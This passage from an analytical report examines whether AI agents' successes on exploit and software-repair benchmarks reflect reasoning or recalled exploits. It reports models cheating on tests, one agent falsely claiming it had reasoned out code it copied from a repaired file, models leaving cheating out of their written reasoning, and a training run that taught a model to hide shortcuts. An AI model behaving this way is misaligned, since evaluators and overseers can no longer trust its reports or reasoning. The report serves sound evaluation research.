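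| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| All seven | 575 | 369 | 206 |

The review removed 206 of the 575 captures, or 36 per cent. It also widened the gap between the two strongest models. Mythos Preview captured 8 per cent more secrets than GPT-5.5 but had 31 per cent more accepted successes.

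To test the reviewing agents, two of the researchers independently judged 59 runs. They excluded one run that both were unsure about, leaving 30 exploits that used the intended flaw and 28 that didn't. Codex with GPT-5.5 agreed with the human verdict on all 58, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In normal use, both agents reviewed each run and people settled any disagreement. The agents agreed on 294 of 313 runs.

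Claude Code was the only reviewer of the runs by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which made up 262 of the 575 captures. In both of its errors in the human check, it accepted an exploit that used an unrelated flaw. If it accepted 2 in 28 such exploits throughout, it wrongly accepted about seven of these runs, which is too few to change the overall result.

These checks suggest that the reviewers could tell which flaw an agent used. They provide no evidence about how well the reviewers could recognise a remembered exploit, because the researchers only judged whether each exploit reached and triggered the intended faulty code, which a copied public exploit for the right flaw would also do. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many captures the reviewers rejected for reproducing a public exploit.

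Recognising a copied exploit would be difficult. ExploitGym blocked nearly all web access, so an agent that reproduced a public exploit would usually have done so from memory. The transcript would then show no search or download, so the reviewer would have to know the public exploit already or infer the copying from the code.

Checking how a success came about matters most for some of the kernel tasks, which come from a Google competition whose entries include working exploits and detailed write-ups. Wang and colleagues consider success on kernel tasks an especially strong sign of advanced ability, partly because the work is difficult. GPT-5.5 had 22 kernel successes and Mythos Preview had 12, while no other model had more than one. The gap may well reflect ability, but better recall of these write-ups could also contribute. Models are less likely to recall a complete exploit for many of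 the other vulnerabilities in ExploitGym, because no full solution is widely available.

Some of the rejected runs may be better evidence of inference than the accepted ones. When Wang and colleagues read transcripts of rejected runs, they usually found that the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. Less often, the agent decided it couldn't exploit the intended flaw and searched for another. In both cases, the agent found a flaw the task description hadn't mentioned, though it may have already known about it, since old software often has several published flaws.

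Requiring agents to exploit a particular flaw makes scores easier to compare, but it can exclude an agent that found a different exploit on its own, as with ProtoArena's verifier.

### A ProtoArena run in outline

Miao and colleagues describe one ProtoArena run in more detail. GLM-5.3, working at the effect-only level, attacked a DNS server in a variant of one of the benchmark's environments. It succeeded with a form of cache poisoning, an attack that makes a DNS server store false information and pass it on.

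The agent's first probes failed. It then checked which part of the exchange it controlled before attempting the attack. In two versions of the attack, follow-up queries returned a false address, confirming that the attack had worked. A third version left a sign of success in the server's records, but the follow-up query failed, so it isn't clear whether the server would have passed on the false information.

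The agent responded to failure, found out what it could influence and tested whether the attack had worked. This sequence is good evidence that it didn't just replay a fixed script. An agent inferring the attack from the server's behaviour would probably do all of this.

But a careful agent that remembered cache poisoning would probably do the same. Cache poisoning is one of the best-known attacks on DNS, and an agent that recognised a DNS server could try the versions it knew until one worked. It would still need to check what it controlled, because a published account wouldn't describe how this particular test was set up. Since both explanations predict much the same sequence, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the run should barely change a tester's odds.

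Miao and colleagues chose this run as an illustration, so it also doesn't show how agents achieved the other effect-only successes. They plan to analyse transcripts more systematically, mainly to separate failures of probing, reasoning, implementation and execution.

Wang and colleagues describe a run that gives somewhat better evidence of inference. GPT-5.4 received an input that crashed a test build of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the normal one. The agent found by experiment which feature of the input caused the fault, produced a more serious effect in the normal build, and eventually gained control of the program. The flaw became known in October 2025, after the model's stated training cutoff, so the model probably hadn't read about it.

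A reader needs the date as well as the transcript to tell whether the experiments led to the idea or only confirmed one that the model already had. Even then, the agent could have used familiar techniques once it had partial control over memory. The researchers had also turned off several standard defences for this task, and GPT-5.4 failed when they turned them back on.

### Recall that leaves a trace

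Sometimes an agent copies so exactly that its output reveals the source. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes how Endor Labs looked for such copying in a benchmark where agents repair flawed software. Endor Labs sells software-security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code needs checking.

Its review confirmed 182 cases of cheating by various combinations of model and scaffold, and classified 137 of them, or 75 per cent, as recall from training. In six others, agents found a repaired copy of the code in their workspace. Most or all of the remaining 39 involved the project's version history or the web.

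The best evidence of recall was distinctive text from the developers' fix that appeared nowhere in the task description. Some agents reproduced comments hundreds of characters long, unusual phrases or even spelling mistakes. Others included the official identifier of a flaw that the task had never named. Two programmers working independently are very unlikely to write the same long comment with the same mistake, though they may well write the same short line of code.

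Some agents' scores fell after the review. The share of tasks in which Claude Code with Opus 4.8 produced secure repairs fell from 23.5 to 14.5 per cent. Endor Labs corrected the scoring at the same time, which may explain part of that drop. The correction could also raise scores, and GPT-5.4 in Codex gained 4.5 points overall. Compagna says removing the newly detected cheating had a larger effect across the leaderboard than the correction did.

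The classification is persuasive in the clearest cases, but Compagna doesn't give an error rate for it. The number of cases it missed is especially uncertain, since an agent that has memorised a repair can write it in different words. Claude models accounted for most of the high counts. They may have memorised more repairs than the other models, or been more likely to reproduce the comments that revealed the memorisation.

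It is also unclear whether similar evidence would appear in tests of protocol attacks. A repair often includes names and comments the developer chose freely, whereas a protocol's rules fix much of what a valid message can contain. Two agents that independently work out the same attack may therefore send almost identical messages, so a close match with a published exploit would be weaker evidence of copying. A program an agent writes to send the messages might still contain copied names or comments.

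Even clear evidence of recall may apply to only part of a success. An agent might copy a standard piece of code from memory and still work out for itself how to use it on the target.

### Gaps in the written reasoning

A reviewer can also read the reasoning a model writes while it works. If the model names a published attack before examining the target, it has probably recalled the attack. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence against recall, because models don't write down everything that influences them.

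For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI used a language model to search transcripts from its security tests for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. All five models it tested attempted to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate of attempted cheating for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 per cent. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the search may have missed some attempts.

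The models often didn't discuss the cheating in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 chose how much to write before each action, and it rarely wrote anything about the actions AISI classed as cheating. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the analysis because it didn't have full access to their reasoning, a problem many outside reviewers share.

Asking the models afterwards didn't reliably reveal how they had succeeded. They didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of these answers may reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules.

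AISI could recognise the omissions by comparing the models' words with their recorded actions. A reviewer looking for recall usually has no such evidence. If a model remembers an attack and doesn't mention it, its next tool call may look just like one it reached by reasoning.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

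Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Language about shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts became 26 per cent more frequent in its solutions. If those signs are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving.

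In a comparable run where the penalty didn't affect the reasoning, the model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the other run. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the percentages don't apply to other models. They also cover only shortcuts, and a model might mention remembered attacks more or less often.

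Instructions might also affect what a model writes about its sources, as Fluri and colleagues suspected in CryptanalysisBench. Endor Labs told agents to base their solutions entirely on their own reasoning. A model given that instruction can't erase a repair from its memory, but it can avoid saying that it remembers one.

In one of Compagna's cases, Claude Opus 4.8 opened a repaired copy of the code in its workspace and wrote that this confirmed the solution it had already reasoned out. It then copied the code character for character, including a comment. The transcript contained no earlier draft or sign of that reasoning. Compagna could check the claim because the agent had opened a file. If the agent had remembered the repair from training, there would have been no such record.
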